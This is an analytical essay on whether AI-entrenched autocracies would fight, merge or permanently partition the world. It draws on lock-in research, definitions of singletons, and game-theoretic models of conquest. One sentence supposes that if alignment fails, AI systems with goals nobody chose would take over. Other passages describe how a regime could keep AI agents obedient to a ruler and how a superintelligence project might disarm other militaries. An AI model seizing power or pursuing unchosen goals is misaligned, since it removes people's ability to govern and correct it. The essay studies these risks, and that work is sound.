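# Several entrenched AI autocracies: conquest, merger or permanent partition

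## How AI could make an autocracy permanent, and why rivals matter

In an autocracy, a few people hold most of the power. Autocrats have always needed other people to help them keep it, including soldiers who fire when told to, officials who run the ministries, and a successor who wants roughly what the old ruler wanted. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might end that dependence. A ruler whose army, police and civil service were made up of AI systems that obeyed only the ruler would have little to fear from anyone inside the country, and might keep power for longer than any government has yet lasted.

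Most writing about permanent AI autocracy imagines one regime ruling the whole world. Suppose instead that two or three countries become such autocracies at about the same time. Each government has automated its army, police and administration, and nobody can overthrow it from within, but it still faces at least one other government about as strong as itself. These governments might fight until one remains, merge by agreement, or keep their borders permanently and divide the planet, and perhaps later space, among themselves. Which of these happens affects how much of the future's value would be lost, and whether a divided world counts as a catastrophe that could ruin humanity's long-term prospects.

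### Autocracy, totalitarianism and lock-in

*Democracy Report 2026*, the V-Dem Institute's yearly survey (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), defines an electoral democracy as a country where everyone can vote in free, fair and recurring elections, parties can form and compete on reasonably level terms, and the winners actually govern. Countries that fall short of this are autocracies. The survey counts 92 of them at the end of 2025, home to 74 per cent of the world's people, and 57 of the 92 still hold elections of some kind.

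Totalitarianism is narrower than autocracy. The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours describes it as the kind of autocracy that forces the entire population into complete subservience to the state through mass violence, surveillance and an official ideology. Discussions of permanent tyranny usually cover the two together, but an entrenched autocracy, meaning a regime with power in few hands that uses AI to make its own fall very unlikely for a very long time, need not be totalitarian. The philosopher William MacAskill points out in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that fictional dystopias tend to show a population that secretly hates its rulers. After advanced AI, however, most new minds would probably be artificial, and their makers could choose what those minds want. A ruler who was certain that the subjects would never rebel would have no reason to spy on them.

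"Lock-in" needs more care. The definition that most later writers use comes from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). Some important feature of the long-run future is locked in at a given moment if, before that moment, there is notable uncertainty about how the feature will turn out, and after it far fewer possibilities have any real chance. Human extinction is a lock-in event in this sense. The chances in question are those that an extremely well-informed observer would give after watching millions of civilisations like ours. (The authors also define a stricter notion, global value lock-in, which concerns the values of all powerful actors at once.)

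The philosopher Toby Ord earlier defined lock-in as a state whose key aspects are almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues don't use this definition because it leaves unclear who would find change impossible. A dictator can always resign, and an AI system built to dislike constitutional change may be quite capable of bringing it about, but what matters is that neither will do so.

### The argument that a regime could last for millions of years

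Finnveden and colleagues assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. Their argument does not require superintelligence. They ask whether an institution with AGI could keep a fixed set of goals more or less forever, and their case has three parts.

The institution must first preserve its goals, and writing does this badly. The Bible, for example, doesn't record enough of its writers' views to show what they would have thought of a dilemma raised by a new technology. A regime could instead store a copy of the ruler's mind, if brain emulation became possible, or an AI that had spent a long time learning the ruler's views on borderline cases, and run it whenever a question arose. Copying errors are a small problem, because the chance that random damage alters most of the copies shrinks exponentially as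 their number grows. Error-free computing takes little extra work, since a calculation of *w* steps takes on the order of *w* log *w* steps with corrections included. If the copies were kept in many places, only a worldwide disaster or a deliberate attack could destroy them all.

The institution's agents must also do what it wants. Human agents have desires of their own, but AI agents might be made to have fewer, and a regime could test them in thousands of simulated crises or inspect their internal workings. Making AI systems reliably pursue the intended goals is known as the alignment problem, and nobody has solved it. The authors think that a permanent regime could get by with solving an easier version, in which the systems need only human-level ability and goals close enough to the ruler's. Those goals may still drift slowly as the systems learn about the world. To guard against this,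 the regime could frequently reset its systems to a tested state, have fresh copies check the decisions of experienced ones, or put important questions to many copies and take the majority view. A very nervous regime could forbid whole lines of philosophical or technical enquiry.

Last, the institution must survive threats from outside. Natural disasters are a minor worry, because Ord puts the existential risk from all of them together at about one in 10,000 per century, and a society of machines could survive a few years without sunlight. People are more dangerous. The paper's extreme case is one loyal AI watching each person around the clock. In 2022, hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain rented for about ten dollars an hour, and the paper predicts that the price will fall far. Surveillance on that scale would use only a small part of a rich automated economy.

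The argument's proponents regard the parts about memory and outside disruption as solid. They are less certain about the part on faithful agents, because they cannot identify and exclude every possible source of drift, and that seems the right part to doubt. They are especially confident that a society could stay stable for millions of years on Earth, which a stagnant society could manage, and they see at least a 20 per cent chance that stability for trillions of years is feasible. These claims are about what somebody could build, and the proponents only briefly discuss whether anybody would. If alignment fails altogether, they think the likelier result is rule by AI systems whose goals nobody chose, in which case the question of what human autocrats do to one another would hardly arise.

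### What has ended regimes so far

According to 80,000 Hours, no oppressive regime has yet lasted unchanged for much more than a century. Finnveden and colleagues trace the past instability of states to four overlapping causes, and AI affects some of them more than others.

AI does most to protect an autocracy against internal rebellion. Some revolts succeed because the regime's own essential supporters, usually the army or the security forces, launch them or stand aside. Automation could replace those supporters. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes how even dictators now rely on a coalition whose members can desert, and how drones and robots that follow orders with total loyalty would remove that dependence. The regime could save a snapshot of one perfectly loyal model and keep replacing its workforce with fresh copies. Other revolts succeed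 even though the regime's supporters resist them, but these become hopeless once the gap in force between rulers and ruled is wide enough.

An autocracy can also change when its leader dies, because the successor may want something different. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks this was the largest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. AI systems do not age, and AI-driven medicine might stop rulers from ageing too. MacAskill imagines Stalin, in the 1950s, uploading his mind or training a close imitation of it, then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Such a regime could last indefinitely "absent external interference".

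Technological and social change is harder for a regime to prevent. Agriculture led people to live close together and favoured hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. This kind of change stops at technological maturity, when essentially all important technologies have been invented. It may stop mattering earlier if one coalition is already so strong that no invention could let anyone else overtake it. But a regime with full power over its own population can at most control which inventions appear at home, and cannot stop its rivals from inventing.

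AI that makes a government secure against its own people does not thereby protect it from foreign intervention. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years because other states defeated it. The Aztec empire fell after about a century to Spanish invaders and their local allies. Finnveden and colleagues rightly answer that foreign intervention would not matter in a highly unified world, but this leaves open what happens in a world that is not unified.

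All four sources are still at work in 2026. AI already helps autocrats. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026), based mostly on evidence gathered in the summer of 2025, describes a policing platform in Xinjiang that pools medical, biometric, location and communications data on the Uyghur minority. It also describes a face-recognition system in the Moscow metro, introduced as a way to pay fares, that by 2022 had led to the detention of 141 residents over protests. Police also arrested past protesters ahead of big holidays. The technology is cruder than it sounds, since the Xinjiang platform uses simple rules rather than machine-learning predictions to mark people for detention. The same study finds pooled databases and weak oversight in American and British police systems too. None of this has made a regime safe. Iran's government crushed a protest movement in January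 and imposed the longest nationwide internet shutdown on record, according to Freedom House's *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (2026). The United States and Israel attacked the country in February. By late March, HeraldNet's *It's a free country — for 21 percent of the world* (2026) listed both Ali Khamenei and Venezuela's Nicolás Maduro among long-reigning autocrats removed from power. The same article counts nine African countries with successful coups since 2019. In Bangladesh, a decade of what Freedom House calls expansive censorship and surveillance did not save Sheikh Hasina. Humans still staff the armies and the police, and no regime is yet locked in.

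### The case that the argument leaves out

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden et al.) concludes that an institution could pursue its agenda for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, if a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and give it the means to defend itself. The paper's analysis of defence against hostile actors likewise assumes a "dominant institution", one whose military and economic superiority nobody contests. Such an institution stays dominant by preventing others from acquiring weapons of mass destruction, escaping into unclaimed parts of space, or growing to similar strength. An autocracy that already has a rival of similar strength has failed to prevent the third, and it probably cannot stop that rival from doing the first two.

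Rivals also complicate the earlier argument about faithful agents. One reason the authors think the easier version of alignment would be enough is that a dominant institution could ban every AI system outside its control. Its own systems could then be slow, expensive and thoroughly inspected without anyone overtaking it. The most drastic cures for drift, which are to stop improving AI or to halt technological progress altogether, also depend on having no rival. A regime that froze its technology while a rival kept inventing would be very stable until the rival attacked. When a ruler faces an equally powerful rival, measures that protect the ruler's values can conflict with those that protect the ruler's territory.

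The paper sets out to show that extreme stability is feasible, and one feasible route is enough for that, so none of this is a mistake. It also briefly discusses what would happen if a locked-in civilisation met an alien civilisation that was its equal. According to the paper, if neither could threaten territory the other already occupied, each could stay locked in, but if invasion were possible, the outcome is difficult to predict. It can leave the question open because it expects no such meeting for billions of years, whereas several entrenched autocracies on one planet would be in contact from the start.

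80,000 Hours describes a similar sequence, in which a would-be eternal regime must first dominate a substantial fraction of the world and then entrench itself by eliminating external competition and internal resistance. But its overview suggests that the most likely way for totalitarianism to shape the long-term future may be more modest. A totalitarian actor takes over one of today's great powers, entrenches itself there, and has a say in matters such as who governs space. This could happen in more than one country.

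MacAskill, writing in August 2025, comes closest to stating what a regime without world dominance would need. A country could use AGI to lock in its institutions, and they could last indefinitely if the country eventually became the global hegemon or "was able to stably retain a share of ...". The second possibility makes a permanent partition conceivable. MacAskill mentions one way it could happen, which is that defence permanently takes far fewer resources than attack. Without some such condition, the automated police and the immortal ruler protect the regime only until it loses a war.

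### Lock-in escape velocity

A regime can become permanent in stages. MacAskill imagines the leaders of a world government who can be fairly sure of staying in power for ten years. They use that time to make it very likely that they will stay for another twenty, and then use those twenty years to secure another forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Short-term control becomes indefinite because each period is long enough to build the means of surviving the next. The point of no return may therefore come well before the technology for permanent rule exists. Finnveden and colleagues had already described the same process for a dominant actor, which might invest at first in a few decades of stability and later in a few hundred years.

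If the regime has a 10 per cent chance of falling in every period, however long the period is, its chance of surviving ten periods, or a little over 10,000 years, is about 35 per cent, and it is certain to fall eventually. If the danger instead halves each period, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, the chance that the regime never falls is about 81 per cent. Very long survival therefore depends on the danger shrinking fast enough from one period to the next. A government that faces only its own subjects has a good chance of making it shrink, because each year of control yields better surveillance and more loyal machines.

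A regime with no internal danger could still face a steady 1 per cent chance each year of losing a decisive war to a neighbour. It would then have a 10 per cent chance of falling in its first ten years and, if it survived each earlier period, an 18 per cent chance in the following twenty and a 33 per cent chance in the forty after that. The risk per period would have to fall for the regime to become permanent, but here it rises, and the regime has only an even chance of lasting about seventy years. Better policing at home would not reduce the risk of losing a war. That risk would fall only if the rival disappeared, if the two sides reached an agreement that neither could later break, or if attacking became so damaging to the attacker that neither would ever try it.

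## One regime, many regimes, and the arrangements in between

A regime with no surviving rivals would rule the world alone. A world where rivals survive, kept apart by a treaty or by the losses an attack would bring, is harder to describe, because the phrase "a single global regime" combines three facts that can vary separately: how many highest authorities the world has, how many sets of values they enforce, and whether the borders between them can still move.

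### Authority, values and borders

A highest authority is a person or body that nobody else can overrule. A world could have one such authority permanently while its values remained open to change. An elected world parliament, for example, might reverse its own policies every few years.

Two regimes can also share values without settling who has authority. The Soviet Union and China were both communist states in 1969, when their troops fought over an island in the Ussuri River. *Paths to singleton*, an outline of how one agent might come to control the future, assumes that agents with the same utility function (the same ranking of all possible outcomes) will coordinate so well that they are in effect one agent. That assumption is reasonable for two AI systems that both want the same forest preserved, since either would be content to let the other do it. It does not cover two rulers who both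 believe that the world needs one supreme leader but each want to be that leader, because they rank the outcomes in opposite ways despite sharing a doctrine.

Borders can move while the number of authorities stays the same. In *Why a World State is Inevitable*, the political scientist Alexander Wendt (2003) borrows a distinction between "constitutive" wars, which threaten a state's existence, and "positional" wars, which states fight for territory or some other gain. Two regimes could trade provinces through positional wars for centuries and still be two regimes. Even if impregnable defences froze the borders, a country might still have a revolution or decide to join its neighbour.

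Many discussions of advanced AI consider only one of the three. *The Polarity Problem*, for instance, calls a future unipolar if a single superintelligence shapes it and multipolar if several do. This distinction counts the authorities but doesn't specify whether they want different things or can take anything from one another.

### World government, hegemony, singleton and partition

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) defines world government as all humankind united under one common political authority. Writers disagree about how much such an authority must do. Richard Falk, whom the entry quotes, requires compulsory third-party settlement of disputes, complete disarmament of states, a global legislature that can enforce its laws, and some centralised leadership. Wendt requires only a global monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence and a procedure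 for making decisions about the use of force that bind every member. His world state could keep national armies, leave culture and the economy to its members, and have no single leader. He thinks a completed European Union, extended to the whole world, would qualify.

Hegemony is the dominance of one regime over all others, reached by conquest, threat or faster growth. The other governments may survive, with their own flags and ministries. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008) contrasts a genuinely international authority with a Pax Americana, in which the United States would govern the world. Supporters of a Pax Americana thought it could come about with less upheaval than a true world state.

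"Singleton" is the broadest of these terms. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines it as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". That agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it controls the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that enforced a few background rules and otherwise went unnoticed. Separate cultures could also form one if they had all come to accept fundamentally the same values. All singletons can solve global coordination problems, such as arms races or a wasteful rush to colonise space. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if there were independent space colonies within reach. Bostrom thinks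 it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton.

A partition divides the world among several entrenched autocracies, none of which rules the others. In a treaty-bound partition, the regimes have an agreement about borders, and perhaps weapons, that none of them would gain by breaking. An unregulated partition may look the same on a map, but its borders hold only as long as attacking them would do the attacker more harm than good. Guive Assadi makes a similar distinction in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, though the worry there is that competition might push the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. Assadi thinks three things could prevent this: a world government, strong coordination among many states, or a defensive advantage so great that each government could ignore what the others were doing. A treaty-bound partition depends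 on coordination, while an unregulated one probably needs the defensive advantage to last.

### When a treaty makes a singleton

Bostrom's definition also covers a case with no government. Suppose a moral code requires its followers to favour one another. Once enough agents accept the code and can check who is complying, the holdouts do better by joining, so the code may spread to everyone. If it is detailed enough to make the whole world act together towards common goals, the code and its followers are a singleton.

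A treaty among autocrats could work in the same way. Three regimes might fix their borders, cap their armies, and promise to join forces against whichever of them cheats. If each can see what the others are doing, cheating doesn't pay, because the cheat faces two opponents at once. Nobody rules over the three, yet together they control the allocation of territory and can suppress threats to the arrangement. The Abbé de Saint-Pierre proposed something close to this for the princes of Europe in 1713. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the plan, the princes would form an irrevocable alliance, submit their quarrels to a permanent congress, and jointly attack any member who defied it. (Two regimes on their own have no third party to punish a cheat, and would need some other enforcer, such as AI systems that both could verify and neither could redirect.)

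Most treaties fall well short of this. Hobbes thought leagues between states profitable "for the time they last", and Kant wanted a federation of free states that would acquire no power like that of a state. In Wendt's account of collective security, states defend one another but remain sovereign, so the others have no right to stop a member from leaving and then rearming. Bostrom's definition requires an order that can prevent threats to its own existence, and an order can't do that if its members can leave whenever they feel strong enough.

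Even an unbreakable promise never to cross a border would not by itself stop two sides from racing to claim the asteroids, and a singleton is supposed to be able to settle such races. A partition under a treaty is therefore a singleton only if no party can leave and the treaty has some way of dealing with new disputes. Some partitions could meet both conditions, in which case Bostrom's concept would apply to a world whose rulers detested one another.

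The boundary between one regime and many is unclear even in familiar cases. Assadi is unsure whether the United States was one state or many under the Articles of Confederation, between 1781 and 1789, and a worldwide confederation of that kind would be just as hard to classify. Recent writing on AI sometimes puts the boundary elsewhere. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* describes one scenario in which the nuclear powers move all frontier AI development into a single complex of data centres, under mutual inspection, and build a superintelligence there. It classifies this scenario as multipolar because no nation has a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for complete world domination, though by Bostrom's definition the arrangement might well be a singleton.

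### Four test worlds

World (a) contains three rival superstates with nearly the same doctrine, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. They fight over the territory between them, but none can conquer the others. Judged only by their values, they might look like a single regime. This world would be a singleton if the shared doctrine led the three governments to act together, but each wants victory for itself.

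World (b) contains two regimes with opposed doctrines and a fixed border. If an unbreakable agreement fixes the border and settles later disputes, this is a treaty-bound partition and possibly a singleton. If the border holds only because an attack would be ruinous, the partition is unregulated. The difference might go unnoticed for centuries, until both regimes wanted something that lay on neither side of the border.

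In world (c), one dominant regime has obedient client states. If it can always replace a client ruler who refuses an order, the clients are effectively provinces, even though each has its own government, and the world has one highest authority. Clients might keep their own religions or customs, but only for as long as the dominant regime lets them. A state with its own deterrent may not really be a client. Assadi notes that North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but that its nuclear weapons and the artillery within range of Seoul give it far more than a twentieth of the influence.

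World (d) has several entrenched autocracies and a surviving free region, where people can still replace their government and change their minds about what it should do. The number of authorities doesn't show how many have fixed values. There might be three autocracies that will hold the same values in a million years, alongside a free region whose values may change within a decade. If the autocracies can conquer the free region, its values may not stay open to change for long.

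| World | Highest authorities | Sets of values enforced | Can borders move? | Nearest term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Three rival superstates, similar doctrine | Three | Nearly one | Yes | Unregulated partition |
| (b) Two regimes, opposed doctrines | Two | Two | No | Treaty-bound partition (possibly a singleton) or unregulated partition |
| (c) One dominant regime with clients | One in practice | One, plus any local variety it allows | Only as the dominant regime wishes | Hegemony, and a singleton if no client can resist |
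| (d) Several autocracies and a free region | Several | Several fixed, one open | Depends on the free region's defences | Partition of the autocratic part only |

Whether each of these worlds would count as global lock-in depends on the values that powerful actors might still come to hold, not on the number of rulers.

### Conquest, outgrowth and agreement

Many regimes can become one by conquest, which includes surrender under threat. The conqueror need not be much richer than its victims. In Assadi's example, a nuclear power that alone learns to block missiles could then use its own weapons to conquer the world. Conquest can also involve little fighting. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) suggests that the first project to build superintelligence might disarm every other military without bloodshed and become a world government in practice, even if nobody had planned to found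 one. Other countries might preserve the balance of power by threatening war, or by withholding parts needed to make chips, until the leader gave them access to the model.

A regime can also lose without being attacked if a rival outgrows it. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) explains how this could happen. If two economies grow at the same steady rate, the ratio between them never changes. After AGI, however, a country could turn its output directly into more labour, which would produce more output, so larger economies would grow faster than smaller ones. The article models this with the equation *Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*), where *Y*₀ is a country's starting output, *t* is time, and *k* is a constant. Suppose two countries do not trade, their starting outputs are 2 and 1, and *k* is 0.01 per year. The larger economy begins by growing at 2 per cent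 a year and the smaller at 1 per cent. The larger is six times the size of the smaller after 40 years and 51 times after 49 years. The equation gives the larger economy infinite output in year 50, so it must fail before then, but by that point the smaller country may be too far behind to matter.

Trade makes this harder, because the countries falling behind can combine into a larger economy. The leader therefore needs more than half of world output to begin with. The United States now has about a quarter. Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and by the article's calculation a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 per cent. A more convincing objection, according to the article, is that laggards can copy inventions that the leader had to make from scratch. The article tentatively concludes that the leading AI country probably could outgrow the world,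 but only through a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading.

An entrenched autocracy is unusually well placed to make that effort. An American government would have to stop its own companies from selling abroad, whereas a small group that ran the whole economy through obedient AI systems could forbid the sales itself. If only two autocracies existed and they barely traded, the larger would automatically have more than half of world output. It would still have to keep out spies and stop others from taking apart and copying its machines. Outgrowth matters for partition because a regime can do it without crossing any border. World (b) could turn into world (c) without fighting once the larger regime was strong enough to dictate terms.

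The remaining route is agreement, in which governments hand over power gradually or all at once. A merger goes further than a treaty-bound partition because it replaces the separate regimes with one highest authority. Today's global institutions are far from that. The International Atomic Energy Agency can withhold help with civilian nuclear power from a country it believes is seeking a bomb, but it cannot use force. Assadi reasons that if such bodies could enforce their decisions directly, they would have become a world government. Rousseau thought Saint-Pierre's plan for a European federation was perfectly rational, but he did not expect Europe's princes to accept it voluntarily. He thought only a revolution could bring it about, and that the revolution might do more harm than the federation would prevent. Assadi expects a world government, if one comes, to arise from some combination of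 consent and force.

### Whether the number must fall to one

Wendt argues that a world state is inevitable, and guessed in 2003 that it would arrive within 100 to 200 years. Part of the argument is that states that cannot trust one another compete to invent better arms, which makes war more destructive and small states less able to protect their people. Wendt accepts that this is not enough to produce a world state. As the philosopher Gregory Kavka pointed out, a nuclear aggressor cannot expect to survive the retaliation, so states may prefer a permanent stand-off to giving up their sovereignty.

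Wendt argues that the outcome is inevitable because of a struggle for recognition, an idea taken from Hegel. People and groups want others to treat them as subjects with rights, and some will die for it, so an order that denies them this is unstable in the long run. States therefore move from treating one another as enemies to recognising one another's sovereignty, then to settling disputes peacefully, then to defending one another, and finally to a common authority that can enforce all of this. They may skip stages or slip back. Conquest offers no lasting alternative, because the conquered will break away unless the conqueror recognises them as full subjects. As evidence of a trend, Wendt cites an estimate that the world had 600,000 independent political communities in 1000 BC, compared with about 200 today.

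Shannon (2005) replied in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project* that Wendt's argument for the inevitability of a world state both neglects human choice and depends on it. On this view, a world state is possible, but calling it inevitable distracts from the choices and conditions that might produce one. The political theorist Daniel Deudney, whose work on destructive technology Wendt uses, also doesn't claim that a world state is inevitable, since states might keep tolerating anarchy even though it would eventually end in nuclear war. The trend itself is weaker evidence than it seems. Assadi observes that no state has ever ruled the whole world, and that one which lasted a million years before breaking up would still have governed for only a tiny fraction of the time left to life on Earth.

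Entrenched autocracies further weaken Wendt's argument, which depends on subjects who resent their position and can eventually act on that resentment. Wendt allows that people can be brought up to think they do not deserve recognition, but holds that they still want it and may one day fight for it. A regime policed by loyal machines could defeat them if they fought, and one that designed the minds of most of its subjects might ensure that they never did. The kind of world empire that Wendt considers unstable could then last, and so could a partition between two such empires. The competition in weapons would remain, but Wendt concedes that it can end in a stand-off.

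## Why rival regimes might fight until one is left

Wendt accepts that states might prefer a permanent stand-off to a world state. A simple argument suggests that the stand-off would end anyway, in conquest. It has four premises:

1. Regimes want more territory and resources than they have.
2. Winning a war makes a regime stronger, and so makes its next victory more likely.
3. A regime that has lost everything never comes back.
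4. The rivals have a very long time in which to fight.

If all of these hold, the number of regimes can fall but cannot rise, because each conquest removes one and nothing replaces it. Conquests may be centuries apart, but there is enough time for them to continue until only one regime is left. This requires only that a ruler occasionally finds a war worth starting, even if none of the rulers is reckless.

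Conquered peoples have tended to recover eventually, so conquest has never settled a rivalry permanently. An entrenched autocracy might be the first conqueror able to prevent that recovery. The argument's other premises are less secure than they look, and economists' models help show how much the argument depends on each.

### When an attack pays

*The Strategy of Conquest* (Dziubiński, Goyal and Minarsch, 2017) models a world of kingdoms, each with one ruler, a stock of resources and some other kingdoms within reach. When two rulers fight, the winner takes the loser's entire kingdom, including its borders with third parties, and the loser is out for good. Rulers take turns in random order. On each turn, a ruler may stay at peace or attack one reachable rival after another until it loses or chooses to stop. All rulers look ahead and care only about the resources they can expect to hold at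 the end.

The chance that a ruler with resources *x* beats a ruler with resources *y* is

*x*ᵞ / (*x*ᵞ + *y*ᵞ)

where γ measures how much a material advantage counts. If γ is zero, every war is a coin toss. If γ is very large, the richer side almost always wins.

If a regime with resources of 3 fights a rival with 1, the winner will hold all 4, so each side can expect to hold 4 times its chance of winning.

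| γ | Stronger side's chance of winning | Stronger side (has 3) expects | Weaker side (has 1) expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63% | 2.54 | 1.46 |
| 1 | 75% | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 90% | 3.60 | 0.40 |

With γ at 2, the stronger side expects 3.6, which is more than the 3 it has, so it attacks. With γ at 0.5, it has a 63 per cent chance of winning, but it would be staking 3 to gain 1. It expects only about 2.54, so it does not attack. The weaker side would be staking 1 to gain 3 and expects about 1.46, so it has a reason to attack. When γ is exactly 1, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the resources, and neither expects to gain or lose by fighting. Dziubiński and colleagues call the technology of war "rich rewarding" when γ is above 1 and "poor rewarding" when it is below 1.

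If there are only two rulers and war costs nothing, one of them expects to gain from fighting unless γ is exactly 1 or the two are exactly equal in strength. Peace between them therefore requires something that this basic version leaves out, whichever side the technology favours.

Nobody has a good estimate of γ. Dziubiński and colleagues looked for clear empirical evidence and found none, but they cite Clausewitz, who argued from the Napoleonic wars that an army twice as large as its opponent almost never lost. That would imply a high γ, since a side with twice the resources wins 80 per cent of the time if γ is 2 and 94 per cent if it is 4. An early version of their paper put γ below 1 for nuclear weapons, because a country that has them depends less on its resource base. Automated armies could raise γ, since a regime could turn factories and computing power into fighting strength without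 recruiting anybody. That is a guess, and a few unstoppable weapons would lower γ.

### Why even the weak attack

In their main theorem, Dziubiński and colleagues prove that with three or more rulers and a rich-rewarding technology, in equilibrium every ruler, including the poorest, attacks a neighbour at the first opportunity. When two rulers are left, at least one attacks the other, so the fighting ends only when one ruler holds everything. The map hardly matters, as long as a chain of borders connects every kingdom to every other.

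The richest ruler fights because it can always find an order of attack in which it is stronger than each opponent when they meet, so every fight raises what it can expect to hold. A weaker ruler may attack even when it is likely to lose, because waiting could leave it worse off. Suppose that three regimes hold 3, 2 and 1, that all of them can reach one another, and that γ is 2. The largest regime does best by attacking the smallest and then the middle one. It has a 90 per cent chance of winning the first war and an 80 per cent chance of winning the second, so its chance of ruling the world is 72 per cent. The smallest regime does best by attacking the middle one, with a 20 per cent chance of winning, and then fighting the largest on equal terms. That gives it a 10 per cent chance of ruling the world and an expected holding of 0.6, which is less than the 1 it has now. But if it waits while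 the other two fight, it will face a single enemy of size 5, with a 1 in 26 chance of winning and an expected holding of only 0.23.

The proof shows more generally that when γ is above 1, fighting two rivals in turn is always better than letting one conquer the other and then fighting the winner. At least one ruler is sure to fight to the finish, so the others know that peace is temporary and that the enemy will be bigger later.

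In this model, a ruler can carry out a whole series of conquests before anyone responds. Because this might bias the result, Dziubiński and colleagues also tried a version with one attack per turn. They prove that hegemony is still the outcome if exactly one ruler is strong enough to fight all the others one after another with an advantage each time. For worlds with several such rulers, they relied on calculation. They drew 1,000 random worlds of ten kingdoms for each of 200 combinations of settings, and in every world the rulers fought until one remained. In the abstract of the version published in 2021, they describe a kingdom's growth as slow and uncertain at first, then rapid once it has pulled ahead, and find this consistent with the rise of the first Chinese empire.

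Alliances make a bigger difference. If γ is large and all the other rulers can pool their resources against any attacker, a ruler can conquer the world only if it holds more than half of all resources. If allies must be neighbours, a smaller share may be enough. Imagine nine kingdoms in a line, where the one in the centre has 5 units and the others have 1 each. The centre holds well under half of the total, but it divides the others into two groups of four that cannot join up, and neither group can match it. Regimes with long-range weapons would not have this problem, so any set of them could combine against an aggressor. However, the extension assumes that allies always keep their word, and it doesn't help in a world of two regimes, where there is nobody to ally with.

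### Losses, and rulers who have enough

In the basic model, war destroys nothing, and the only risk is losing. Suppose instead that war destroys a fixed share of the two sides' combined resources. If one side has 3 units, the other has 1 and γ is 2, the stronger side can expect to end up with 3.6 units before subtracting what war destroys. It therefore gains from attacking only if war destroys less than a sixth of the total. When γ is 0.5, the weaker side is the one with a reason to attack, and war must destroy almost a third of the total to deter it.

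When war destroys resources, whether a regime gains by attacking also depends on the gap between it and its rival. If war destroys 10 per cent and γ stays at 2, a regime with resources of 3 still gains by attacking a regime with 1, since it expects to end up with 3.24. Against a rival with 2.8, the fight is too even, and it expects only 2.79. Against a rival with 0.3, it would almost certainly win, but it would still lose by attacking because the war would destroy more than the victim owns. Dziubiński and colleagues show that a poor kingdom can therefore protect richer ones from each other. In their example, rulers with 10 and 9 lie on either side of a small kingdom, γ is 16, and war destroys a fifth of the resources involved. If the small kingdom has less than about 1.79, neither neighbour would gain by fighting its way through, and all three stay at peace. If the two large kingdoms shared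 a border, the richer would attack at once.

Two regimes of exactly equal strength have the least to gain from war. Each has an even chance of doubling its holdings or losing them all, so its expected gain is zero whatever γ is, and any destruction makes it negative. People who imagine a divided world usually picture two or three matched superpowers. Greed would give such powers little reason to fight, but only as long as they stayed matched.

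The model also assumes that a ruler values the hundredth province as much as the first. Dziubiński and colleagues point out that diminishing returns deter war, much as losses from fighting do. If doubling a ruler's resources less than doubles their value to the ruler, the prize is worth less relative to what the ruler could lose. In the earlier example of 3 against 1 with γ at 2, if a ruler's satisfaction is the square root of its resources, the stronger ruler has a satisfaction of about 1.73 now and expects 1.80 from war, so it still attacks, but by a narrow margin. If satisfaction is the fourth root of resources, the stronger ruler has 1.32 now and expects 1.27 from war, so it does not attack.

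So the premise that regimes want more should be narrowed to say that they want it enough to risk what they already have. A ruler who mainly wants to stay alive, comfortable and in charge already has close to the most that resources can provide. One who wants to fill as many worlds as possible with followers of the true faith may never reach that point. If an autocracy permanently fixes its ruler's values, its neighbours will always face the same kind of ruler.

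When γ is below 1, fear of further wars can keep the peace among several rulers, even without losses or diminishing returns. A poorer ruler would gain from a single war against a richer neighbour. But if that war would set off others until one ruler was left, and the whole series would leave every ruler worse off on average, nobody starts. Dziubiński and colleagues prove that such a peace can exist for any number of rulers from four up, given a suitable map and distribution of resources. Their calculations suggest that it is more common when resources are more equal. It fails if one ruler becomes rich enough, because the others would then gain by attacking that ruler despite the risk of further wars.

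### Outsiders and revolts

The economists David Levine and Salvatore Modica reach a similar conclusion with a different model in *Intervention and Peace* (2017). Two societies compete for land that changes hands one piece at a time, and the more land a society holds, the more likely it is to win the next piece. A beaten society can rise again, whereas in *The Strategy of Conquest* a war is all or nothing and its loser never returns.

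A small example shows how strong this effect is. Suppose two regimes share ten provinces, the loser of each battle gives up one province to the winner, and a regime's chance of winning a battle equals its share of the provinces. With five each, both have a 50 per cent chance of ending up with all ten. A regime that captures one province raises its chance to 75 per cent, two raise it to 91 per cent, and three to 98 per cent. If battles were coin tosses, the same gains would raise it to only 60, 70 and 80 per cent. An even balance is unstable because one lucky victory makes the next victory more likely.

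Yet Europe stayed divided for well over a thousand years after Rome fell. Levine and Modica attribute this to outsiders, powers that can interfere in a region but are hard to reach from it. Their main example is England, which was protected by the Channel and repeatedly changed sides in continental wars to support whoever was losing. Such an outsider makes it harder for one victory to lead to the next, because each gain by the stronger side brings in help for the weaker. In September 1950, for example, North Korea was close to conquering the South when the United States landed troops and reversed the war. That success then brought in China on the other side, and the war ended in a stalemate.

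Outside support can limit a war or prolong it, depending on when it arrives. Effective support that arrives only when one side is nearly beaten, or early enough to keep the front near the middle, produces what Levine and Modica call a cold peace, with small clashes along a border. Support that arrives between these two points can keep a destructive war going for decades.

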